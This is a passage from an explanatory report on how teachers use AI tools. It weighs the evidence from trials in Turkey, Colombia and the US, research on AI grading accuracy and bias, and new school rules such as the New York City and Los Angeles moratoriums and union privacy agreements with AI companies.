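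Participants were happiest with Lumi's quiz tool, which writes several questions at once and leaves the instructor to approve them. They had more doubts about its feedback tool. They found the feedback detailed and consistent, and often longer than an instructor under time pressure would write. But it could sound too positive, and the tool sometimes made things up when a student had submitted little text. Some instructors spent so long checking and editing the feedback that they lost much of the time they had hoped to save. Some also said they learned what students misunderstood by reading their work.

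D2L has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own product, which makes these criticisms more believable. But they are instructors' opinions, and the summary doesn't describe any test of whether instructors who used AI feedback came to know less about their students.

Suppose a fifth-grade teacher marks 25 answers to ½ + ⅓ and sees that nine pupils wrote ⅖. They added the numerators and denominators separately, so she knows what to reteach tomorrow. If an AI tool marks the work and shows her only an average score, she loses that information. For errors of this kind, the problem is mostly the tool's design, since a better tool could show her that nine pupils made the same mistake, perhaps more reliably than she would notice it herself late at night.

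The things a teacher notices in student work without looking for them are harder to replace. A pupil may mention in an essay that his father has moved out, or a careful writer may suddenly hand in three rushed lines. Teachers often learn this way that a student needs help. A teacher who hands the reading over to AI might have more time to help struggling students but be less likely to know who they are.

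This is probably less of a danger in elementary schools, where a teacher spends all day with the same children, than in high schools, where a teacher may have more than a hundred students and know some of them mainly through their writing. The danger is also limited for now, since few teachers regularly used AI for grading in 2025.

### Can school leaders protect the time?

The usual reply to the worry about new duties is that school leaders can prevent them. Utecht calls the loss of saved time a leadership problem, and the researchers in Education Week warn schools not to treat saved time as a reason to assign teachers more work. Andrea Malek Ash, who worked on Gallup's 2025 report, advised schools in EdSurge's *Teachers Try to Take Time Back Using AI Tools* (2025) to write an AI policy and ask teachers what support would help them most. A principal could also promise to drop an old form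 for every new one, or to add no meetings for a year.

This advice seems sensible, but nobody appears to have tested whether such promises work. Principals can't cancel forms that the state or district requires. The schools where teachers most need protection may also be the least likely to offer it, because leaders who make their staff feel unimportant are unlikely to guard their time. Most teachers also have little say in the matter. In Massachusetts, only 19% of teachers said they were involved in their school's improvement plan.

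Leaders could also protect the time too strictly. A principal who insisted that teachers spend every saved hour with students would help those who want more of that work, but a teacher close to burning out may need to spend the hour at home.

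## What happens to students when their teachers use AI?

The best evidence comes from a randomized trial in Turkey. Students found their courses slightly less interesting, enjoyable and important when their teachers had an AI assistant. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among students of teachers whose classes had done worse before the trial. Early results from Colombia, by contrast, show gains in math. Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial in American schools.

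### The trial in Turkey

In spring 2025, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth ran a ten-week trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private middle and high schools. They released a draft of their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, in June 2026.

The researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments in 14 schools to three groups. They assigned whole departments because teachers in the same department often share materials. The first group taught as usual. The second got an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and drew on materials from Turkey's official curriculum. The third got the same assistant, plus emails that reported on teachers' use of it and encouraged them to use it more. Teachers in both groups with the assistant had an hour of training. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, by an Australian education blogger who writes as publicanpolicy,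 describes this design.

The assistant had ready-made options for planning and writing exams, and others for addressing misconceptions, adapting work to different students and giving feedback. About 66% of teachers' conversations with it produced materials such as homework, tests and syllabuses, while only 16% concerned misconceptions, feedback or other help with instruction. The median conversation contained two requests from the teacher.

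At the end, students rated their courses and their own confidence. They also took standardized exams set outside the schools, so generous grading by teachers couldn't affect the results. The table shows what changed. The last column gives the new rank of a student who would otherwise have been in the middle, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Which students | Change, in standard deviations | New rank of a middle student |
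|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | All | −0.11 | 46th percentile |
| Exam scores | All | No detectable change | – |
| Exam scores | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.129 | 45th percentile |
| Confidence | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.183 | 43rd percentile |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If students rated their courses from 1 to 5 with a standard deviation of one point, a fall of 0.11 standard deviations would equal one student in nine giving a rating one point lower. No teacher would notice that in a single class, but most education programs also have small effects. *Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) cites an average of about 0.10 standard deviations across more than 700 randomized trials in education. That average comes from test scores, so the comparison with motivation is loose,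 but the loss in Turkey is about as big as the gain from a typical education program.

Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good* reports that the analysis used more than 14,000 student-course observations, about five per student. Students in the same department share teachers and materials, so their answers tend to be correlated. The usual correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per department and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between departments. If we guess that ρ is 0.05, then with 165 observations per department, 14,000 observations carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. The trial could therefore easily have missed a small change in average exam scores, and the results for lower-performing teachers rest on even fewer departments.

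The researchers also didn't measure motivation and confidence before the trial. With only 85 departments, chance could have put a few more of the popular teachers in one group. A survey at the start would have shown whether it did.

### Why might weaker teachers' students lose out?

Barshay reports that Sungu suspects stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft, while weaker ones are more likely to use it as it is. Suppose two biology teachers save time by asking AI for a worksheet on food chains. One deletes two questions on a topic her class hasn't reached and replaces the African savanna with the pond behind the school, so the worksheet suits her students. The other prints it unchanged.

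Sungu thinks motivation falls because teachers who use AI-made material lose their personal voice, and lessons become uniform and a bit boring. Pedro (2026) reports in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* that the researchers also suggest some teachers may think less about their lessons. A teacher who writes her own examples has to work out where students will go wrong. If she skips that step, she may be less ready for their questions, even if the worksheet is good.

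The trial can't confirm any of this, because the researchers did not observe classrooms or analyze the materials. The short conversations are consistent with teachers using the output unrevised, but a teacher could make one request and then spend half an hour rewriting the result in a word processor. The median of two requests also covers teachers in general, and supporting Sungu's explanation would require evidence from the records that weaker teachers revised less than stronger ones.

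The pattern has at least two other possible explanations. The researchers classed teachers as lower-performing if their classes had earned lower marks than others in the same department. Some of those teachers may teach well but have weaker students. In the first English trial, ChatGPT's usual style was too dense for many pupils. If the Turkish assistant's style was also too dense, struggling students would have suffered most, whoever taught them.

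The exams could also have produced part of the pattern. Scores were bunched near the top, so many strong students would have scored close to full marks even if they had learned a little less. Harm would then show up only in classes with lower scores. But the exams can't explain the whole pattern, because confidence also fell in the weaker classes, and an exam's upper limit doesn't affect confidence.

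Motivation fell more among students whose teachers had used AI a lot before the trial. One would expect the reverse, because the assistant was less of a change for teachers who already had something similar. Perhaps they handed over more of their work to it than newcomers did. These teachers also became more pessimistic about whether AI helps students learn, while those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that awe at what AI can do may fade as teachers become aware of its drawbacks. If they are right, a teacher's first impression of a tool is a poor guide to its effect on students.

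Sungu and colleagues also see what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts on behalf of another but has different interests. The teacher saves time on writing a worksheet, but if it is dull, the students are the ones who suffer, and the teacher may never notice.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) registered a trial, *Gen AI Platform for Teachers*, that could test part of the first-draft explanation. They planned to give about 1,200 teachers the same AI platform between January and June 2026. Half would also get good examples, reminders to keep human oversight, and advice on how to write requests to the AI. The platform's records would show whether this guidance leads teachers to revise more. The plan doesn't list student results among its outcomes, so the trial may not show whether students benefit.

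### How far does the Turkish result apply?

As in the Aila trial, teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools. Sungu thinks the results may therefore understate the risk, according to FutureEd. That follows if other AI tools do similar harm, because both groups would then experience some of it. But if teachers gave up a better tool for the new one, the results don't imply a larger risk, because the harm might be specific to this assistant.

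The schools in the trial were private, whereas most American students attend public ones. Kirschner worries that poor students would be hit hardest, because they more often have less effective teachers and less help at home to make up for it. This fear is reasonable but untested, since the trial, as he acknowledges, didn't measure family income. The trial also lasted only one semester. Over a longer period, students might get used to AI-made materials or teachers might get better at using them, but small losses of interest could also build up over several years.

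AI models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. In summer 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) compared one hour of tutoring by AI with one hour by expert human tutors for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Across 13 AI tutors, some of them cheap or lightweight models, pooled score gains were 0.58 percentage points smaller than with human tutors. The difference was small enough for the researchers to call the two equivalent, although they couldn't establish this for the verbal section alone. The students were mostly aged 18 to 23 and used the AI directly. Still, a model that can tutor adults this well should write better seventh-grade worksheets than the model in the Turkish trial did.

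Better models would probably help if the problem was errors or text pitched at the wrong level. They would help less if students missed their teacher's own examples and jokes, and they could make things worse if teachers stopped checking the output because it looked good. Kirschner complains that supporters of classroom technology always respond to bad results by promising that the next version will be better. He has a point about the burden of proof, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out whether the harm persists with newer tools.

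### Studies that found gains

Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales are running a trial in low-income public schools in Bogotá, Colombia. Math teachers in grades 6 to 9 got access to ShaIA, an AI platform for planning lessons. After about three months, students in schools offered the platform scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher in math than those in comparison schools. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

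The estimate is uncertain. The researchers could test students in only 29 of the trial's 158 schools before the school year ended, and they didn't choose those schools at random. Some schools had also turned down the platform or switched groups. Among the 20 tested schools where the original random assignment was intact, the gain was between 0.06 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance. A third method gives about 0.4, but it depends on a handful of schools, and the researchers treat it as an upper bound. They also designed the program with the company that makes ShaIA. Final results are due in late 2026, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can an AI Teaching Assistant Improve Student Learning?*

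If the gain holds up, the difference from Turkey may have a lot to do with how teachers used the tool. Before ShaIA suggests anything, teachers have to describe the class and pick the 10 to 15 factors that matter most for those students, such as whether some are recent migrants, which makes them think about their students first. Teachers were also offered a kick-off session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars, compared with one hour of training in Turkey. On average, they attended about half of the sessions. This support accounted for roughly three-quarters of the program's $9.14 cost per student, and the gain could come from the training as much as from the AI.

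The teachers' light use of ShaIA is a reason to doubt the gain in math scores. About three-quarters of them used it at least once, and those who did used it about nine times. A gain of twice the average effect in education trials would be surprising after so little use of a planning tool.

The American evidence comes from a weaker design and shows a smaller effect. *Generative AI in K-12 Classrooms*, a midyear report on the Colleague AI platform, compares 12,005 students in two Washington State districts. Three hours of use by teachers was associated with reading scores 0.025 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 51st, but there was no such association in math. Teachers averaged only about 0.7 hours, including those who never used the platform. At that level, the implied gain in reading is less than 0.01 standard deviations.

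Even that small gain may not be real. When use was measured in hours, a link this strong would appear by chance about 6% or 7% of the time, although the evidence was somewhat stronger when use was measured by number of messages. Teachers chose whether to use the platform, and those who did may have been more energetic to begin with. The analysis also averaged use over nearly four teachers per student, so it could link a science teacher's lesson planning to a child's reading score. The platform's developers co-wrote the report, though they acknowledge most of these problems.

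AI can also help people teach without producing material for students. In their review, Fesler and colleagues found that tools that give human tutors regular feedback can improve both their teaching and their students' results, especially for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. This is nearly the opposite of the Turkish pattern. Unlike a teacher who can hand out a finished worksheet without thinking about it, a tutor who gets advice still has to do the explaining.

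A much larger trial may soon show whether planning tools help. *The Impacts of AI Tools for Instruction on Learning* (Biehl, 2026) describes a trial in 400 public secondary schools in the Dominican Republic that gives math teachers training and one of three AI platforms. The trial's main outcome is students' end-of-year math exams, and it runs until January 2027.

### Are AI-made materials as good as teachers' own?

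Most teachers who use AI think it makes their work better. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 64% of those who used it to modify materials for students' needs said the quality was higher, as did 61% of those who used it for insights from student data. Teachers can judge whether a worksheet is clear and covers the topic, so these ratings deserve some weight. But teachers were rating work they had chosen to do with AI, and they couldn't see how the same lesson would have gone without it.

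The Turkish students' ratings don't necessarily contradict this. Each worksheet may be tidier than the one the teacher would have made, while the course as a whole becomes duller. The two English trials could have missed this too. Teachers who compared the resources found no loss of quality, but they judged samples rather than a whole term of lessons, and sameness is hard to spot in a sample. The trials also didn't test what pupils had learned. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, fewer than one in five teachers in the trial of Aila felt that the tool had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. That makes a large effect on pupils unlikely in either direction.

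Some researchers claim more than their evidence supports. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of students learned from plans written entirely by ChatGPT and another from teachers' plans. The groups' scores on a 25-question test did not differ significantly (t = 0.851, p = 0.400), and the paper concludes that the AI plans were "at least as effective". If the researchers used an ordinary t-test, these results imply that only about 40 students took part. With 20 in each group, the margin of error is about 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could have missed a loss five times as large as the drop in motivation in Turkey.

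The quality of a lesson plan also depends on which AI model writes it. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors make more than 2,000 pairwise comparisons of AI-written lesson plans. The tutors clearly preferred some models to others, and Anthropic's Opus models did especially well. They compared AI plans only with each other, so the results can help a school choose a tool but can't show whether the best AI plans are better than a good teacher's.

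The Turkish assistant didn't prevent the drop in motivation, even though it was built for teachers and tied to the national curriculum. Many people recommend tools built for education over general chatbots. Pearson and Jensen, whose survey of almost 3,400 teachers in New South Wales is discussed by publicanpolicy, argue that general tools don't reliably reflect how students learn, and they may be right.

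### Grading and feedback

Students are less comfortable with teachers using AI to grade than to plan lessons. In a related survey that Gallup cites, 51% of students thought teachers should be allowed to use AI for tasks like planning lessons, and 20% disagreed. For grading, 39% supported allowing it and 31% opposed it. Most teachers who use AI for grading think it improves their grading.

Studies of AI grading usually check how closely it matches human graders. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) cites a finding that 70% of AI grades fell within 10% of the teacher's score, but only 30% matched exactly. On a 100-point essay, ten points can be a whole letter grade. ChatGPT also gave more mid-range scores than human graders did, which is unfair to the best writers and hides how much help the weakest need.

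Better systems do well on essays. The same review reports scores of 0.75 to 0.86 on quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives more weight to larger disagreements. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. For short answers, the range was 0.44 to 0.72, but those figures date from 2022, before ChatGPT was widely available. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), which covers studies up to August 2025, also found that agreement varied substantially, and it calls for more research, particularly on younger writers.

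Human graders disagree with each other, so AI graders shouldn't be expected to match them perfectly. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that when several models graded essays from nationwide school exams, their errors were often no larger than the differences between human graders. However, all but one of the models were consistently harsh or lenient. A teacher who knows this can correct for it. If a tool takes two points too many off every essay, she can add them back without changing how her students rank.

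A bias that affects only some students is harder to fix than one that affects everyone equally, because raising every grade by the same amount doesn't correct it. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two open-weight models, a Llama model and Qwen 2.5, gave lower scores than humans did to essays with informal language or non-native phrasing. A student who is still learning English could lose marks for style on an essay meant to test her argument.

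The paper suggests limiting automated grading to objective subjects until someone solves this. But the scores the two models gave in math had essentially no correlation with the human scores, so that advice looks premature for these models. The correlation could be near zero because the human scores hardly varied, though, and the best current models are far stronger at math than these two.

The most encouraging results on AI feedback come from a trial in five British secondary schools, where human tutors reviewed every message that LearnLM, an AI model adapted for teaching, drafted for students working on math problems. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the tutors approved about three-quarters of the drafts with little or no editing, and the students did at least as well as those who had human tutors alone. The tutors could reject a bad hint before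 a student saw it. A teacher who uses AI to comment on essays can catch bad comments in the same way only if she reads them before returning the essays.

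## What guidance and rules do teachers have for using AI?

Most American teachers have no written rules for using AI in their own work. In early 2026, only 18% of public school teachers told Gallup they had received formal guidance on it. That September, the two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, imposed strict limits on AI, mainly for students. New York's teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

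### What schools tell teachers

Gallup surveyed 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026 and asked what guidance they had received on using AI for each of ten tasks. It counted written policies and official direction as formal guidance, and conversations or shared norms as informal. According to Ash and Senseman, 18% of teachers had formal guidance on at least one task, 48% had only informal guidance, and 34% had none. The Walton Family Foundation gives a margin of error of 2.5 points.

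Gallup also asked teachers who had guidance on a task whether the guidance encouraged them to use AI. The table shows four of the tasks, and its last column combines the two answers for all teachers whose job includes the task. The 71% comes from Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark*.

| Task | No guidance | Encouraged to use AI, among those with guidance | Encouraged to use AI, among all |
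|---|---|---|---|
| Getting feedback or coaching on their own teaching | 71% | About 30% | 9% |
| One-on-one instruction or tutoring | 69% | 35% | 11% |
| Grading and feedback | 58% | 36% | 15% |
| Making worksheets and assignments | 47% | 54% | 29% |

Guidance is most common for preparing materials, which is also where teachers use AI most. For grading, 58% of teachers had no guidance and another 23% had guidance that neither encouraged nor discouraged AI, so about four in five had to decide for themselves whether to use it. About 4% had guidance that discouraged it.

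These figures are based on what teachers remember receiving. A teacher who never opened her district's policy would probably answer "no guidance", so the share of districts with a policy could be well above 18%, though a policy that teachers haven't seen doesn't help them much.

Teachers in poorer schools are less likely to have guidance on using AI. Gallup found that 59% of teachers had some guidance on making worksheets and assignments with AI in schools where at most a quarter of students get subsidized lunches, compared with 49% in schools where more than three-quarters do.

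Arman Jaffer, who runs the AI company Brisk Teaching, told Axios that guidance is hard for districts to manage because teachers can use AI in such different ways. For example, an elementary teacher might use it very differently from a teacher of advanced high school math. He also said that administrators have often treated AI as just another optional tool.

### Does guidance help?

In Gallup's 2025 survey, teachers in schools with an AI policy saved an average of 2.3 hours a week, about a third more than the 1.7 hours saved in schools without one. These averages include teachers who don't use AI, so the gap could come entirely from more teachers using AI in schools with a policy, rather than from each user saving more time. Gallup estimated that weekly users saved 5.9 hours a week. At that rate, the averages would be 2.3 and 1.7 hours if 39% of teachers in schools with a policy used AI weekly,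 compared with 29% elsewhere, and nobody else saved any time.

A policy might lead more teachers to use AI by reassuring them that it's allowed. But principals also have more reason to write a policy if their teachers already use chatbots. School wealth could explain both the policies and the higher use, since wealthier schools give more guidance and may also have better technology. Teachers who use AI are also probably more likely to know whether their school has a policy. A district could test whether its policy increases use by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its schools a term before the rest.

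Even then, the result would depend on the AI policy, which could be a near-total ban or a list of recommended tools. A principal couldn't use the average effect of having a policy to decide what to write in one.

Training is somewhat more common than formal guidance. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that about half of teachers had received some training or information about AI from someone at their school, according to GovTech. Since 85% of the teachers surveyed had used AI, roughly a third or more of all teachers must have used it without receiving any training or information from their school. Even a single email could count as "information."

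The largest training effort may be the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York City. It aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, about a tenth of the country's teachers, according to K-12 Dive. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) set it up with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in a five-year, $23 million partnership, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026). The $23 million comes to less than $60 per teacher, so most will get a short course at best unless the academy raises more money.

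### New York City's moratorium

On 2 September 2026, New York City announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from 2-K, its program for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. The moratorium affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The city made exceptions for some students, including those with disabilities or learning English. In high schools, it allowed five pilot programs with at most 50,000 students and some use in career programs.

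Teachers may keep using AI for "instructional planning and operational tasks" if the tools meet the city's safety standards. The announcement doesn't mention grading. But the night before, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reported that a presentation by city education officials barred teachers from using AI for grading, managing crises and decisions about promotion or graduation. *NYC’s DOE AI Ban?* (Hidalgo, 2026), a guide from the civic technology group BetaNYC, lists much the same limits and adds that teachers may use AI to translate and to write messages.

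Little changes for the seventh-grade history teacher with the Stamp Act passage. She can still have an approved tool rewrite it at three reading levels, but she can't let most of her students ask a chatbot to simplify it, and she can't have AI grade their answers.

The limits on teachers weren't entirely new either. According to Gould, the city had issued "traffic light" guidance in March that allowed AI for lesson planning and drafting messages but barred it for deciding grades, discipline and special education plans. News 12 reported that the guidance only discouraged AI for grading, so a teacher who followed the local news could have been unsure whether grading with AI was barred.

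Some New York City teachers will lose software they relied on. The city said it would drop more than 38 programs or disable their AI features, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026). One of them is Amira, an AI reading tutor. Classes began the following week, and Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that key details, including which tools were affected, were still unclear.

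The moratorium also does not cover the kind of use that lowered students' motivation in the Turkish trial, where teachers had the AI assistant and students did not. A city worried about that result would also have to look at how teachers use AI to prepare lessons.

### The restrictions in Los Angeles

Los Angeles school district officials announced on 1 September that software now blocked all generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*). The restriction applies to all students for the 2026-27 school year while the district reviews its AI policies (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

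A block on students' devices doesn't stop a teacher from planning lessons with a chatbot on her own computer. The district's other limits on teachers are less clear and may change. *How will LAUSD students use AI?* (Dale, 2026) reports that the review also covers how educators use AI.

Both districts blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release in late 2022 and had softened their positions by the following summer, according to *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In less than four years, New York has gone from a ban to an embrace, then to cautious guidance, and now to a partial ban. It would be understandable if a teacher there didn't rebuild her lessons around the latest rule.

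### Student data and Claude for Teachers

In July 2026 Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers, a version of its Claude chatbot that is free for verified American K-12 educators. Education Week reported that teachers could upload student rosters, test data and attendance records to plan instruction. These uploads raise the question of what happens to the data.

On 10 November the AFT and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers, announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic. The company may use student data only for authorized educational purposes and may never sell it or use it for targeted advertising, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026). Schools control how long the company keeps the data. Educators stay in charge of teaching and other important decisions, and Anthropic must explain in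 plain language how its products work and where they fall short. The terms apply to the company's existing agreements with school districts, according to Modan's *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026).

The agreement follows a standard that Microsoft signed in September. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) bans companies from training AI models on student or educator data, with a narrow exception for safety and security. Companies must delete data from active systems within 180 days of a school's request and report a breach within 72 hours. The academy will also teach educators not to let AI grade work without human review, recommend discipline or decide which students need special education. But the contract binds the company and the academy, so a teacher who gives students AI grades without reviewing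 them doesn't break it.

Teachers who sign up on their own may have less protection. The September standard covers products that a school or district licenses. If Anthropic's version defines covered products the same way, a teacher with an individual account has to rely on the company's ordinary K-12 terms. Those terms include some of the same promises. Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers* rules out training models on teachers' conversations and selling student data.

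However, under the rules on the same page, teachers with individual accounts may not enter identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorized them to make that decision. Anthropic had clarified in August that uploading student work without district approval could break the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, according to Sparks. So a teacher can get an account in minutes but needs her district's permission to use one of its most useful features. Since most teachers have no formal guidance on AI, many probably don't know whether they have that permission.

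A district account solves this problem, but the district can turn on a feature that lets it read or delete any teacher's chats and files. That makes sense for protecting students, but a teacher might hesitate to ask for advice about a lesson that went badly if her employer could read the chat.

Removing names from student data doesn't always keep students anonymous. Sparks imagines one teacher giving AI a student's essay about a family fight on vacation in Maine, and another asking AI for a letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after a trip there. Together, the two requests could identify the child. Researchers haven't tested this with student data, but they have shown that AI models can often identify people by combining details from other kinds of anonymized data.

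The union may also have a conflict of interest, because Anthropic and Microsoft help pay for its academy. Still, it got both companies to accept terms that a district can enforce in its own contract, and most districts could not have won that much alone.

### State and federal rules

Federal privacy laws such as FERPA limit what teachers can upload, but they don't cover whether a teacher should plan a lesson or grade an essay with AI. The AFT says there are no meaningful federal or state rules on AI in schools. The union has some reason to stress this, since a lack of rules makes its own agreements look more important.

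*Here's How Teachers Really Feel About the Rise of AI* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports that 40% of state education technology officials surveyed in 2025 said their state had released AI guidance. That share has probably risen since. Such guidance is usually advisory.

Some critics think legislators should have acted before the unions had to. One of them, Golin, told Common Dreams that the Microsoft agreement "places an unfair burden on schools". AFT president Randi Weingarten also hopes the safeguards will become law.

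### Rules first, or room to experiment?

People who want rules in place before schools use AI argue that schools adopted it before anyone knew whether it was good for children. Haimson's *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI* asked New York to stop signing contracts for AI products and to pause the student-facing ones already in use. At the mayor's press conference, a state senator who used to teach middle school math gave a practical reason for rules: when an app that solved math problems from a photo came out in the 2010s, the city had no policy, and teachers had to work out how to respond by themselves.

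The opposing worry is that rules stop teachers from finding good uses of AI. Before New York released its new policy, the schools chancellor told principals to pause all software purchases, according to Gould. A teacher who had found a promising tool for struggling readers would have had to wait. The technology group Tech:NYC accepted the need for guardrails but wanted high school students to get more than an hour a week with AI career tools. In Los Angeles, education experts and students had mixed reactions to the restrictions, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

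Written rules can encourage teachers to use AI. Among those with formal guidance on making student materials, 69% said it encouraged them to use AI, compared with 51% of those with only informal guidance. This may be partly because schools that favor AI were the first to write policies. Gallup also did its survey before the September restrictions. Still, the gap suggests that teachers with no policy aren't necessarily freer to experiment, since they may hold back for fear of breaking a rule they haven't heard of.

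Firm rules are most justified for grading and student data, where a mistake harms a pupil who may never find out about it. They are less justified for lesson planning, where teachers can catch mistakes before they affect pupils. New York's policy roughly follows this distinction.

The city's plan for gathering evidence is less convincing. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, apart from research sponsored by AI companies. But the city is running its pilots only in high schools, so they will produce little evidence about younger children before the moratorium ends. The announcement also doesn't mention choosing the pilot classes by lottery. Without a lottery, it will be hard to tell whether any improvement came from the AI or from the teachers who volunteered to try it.
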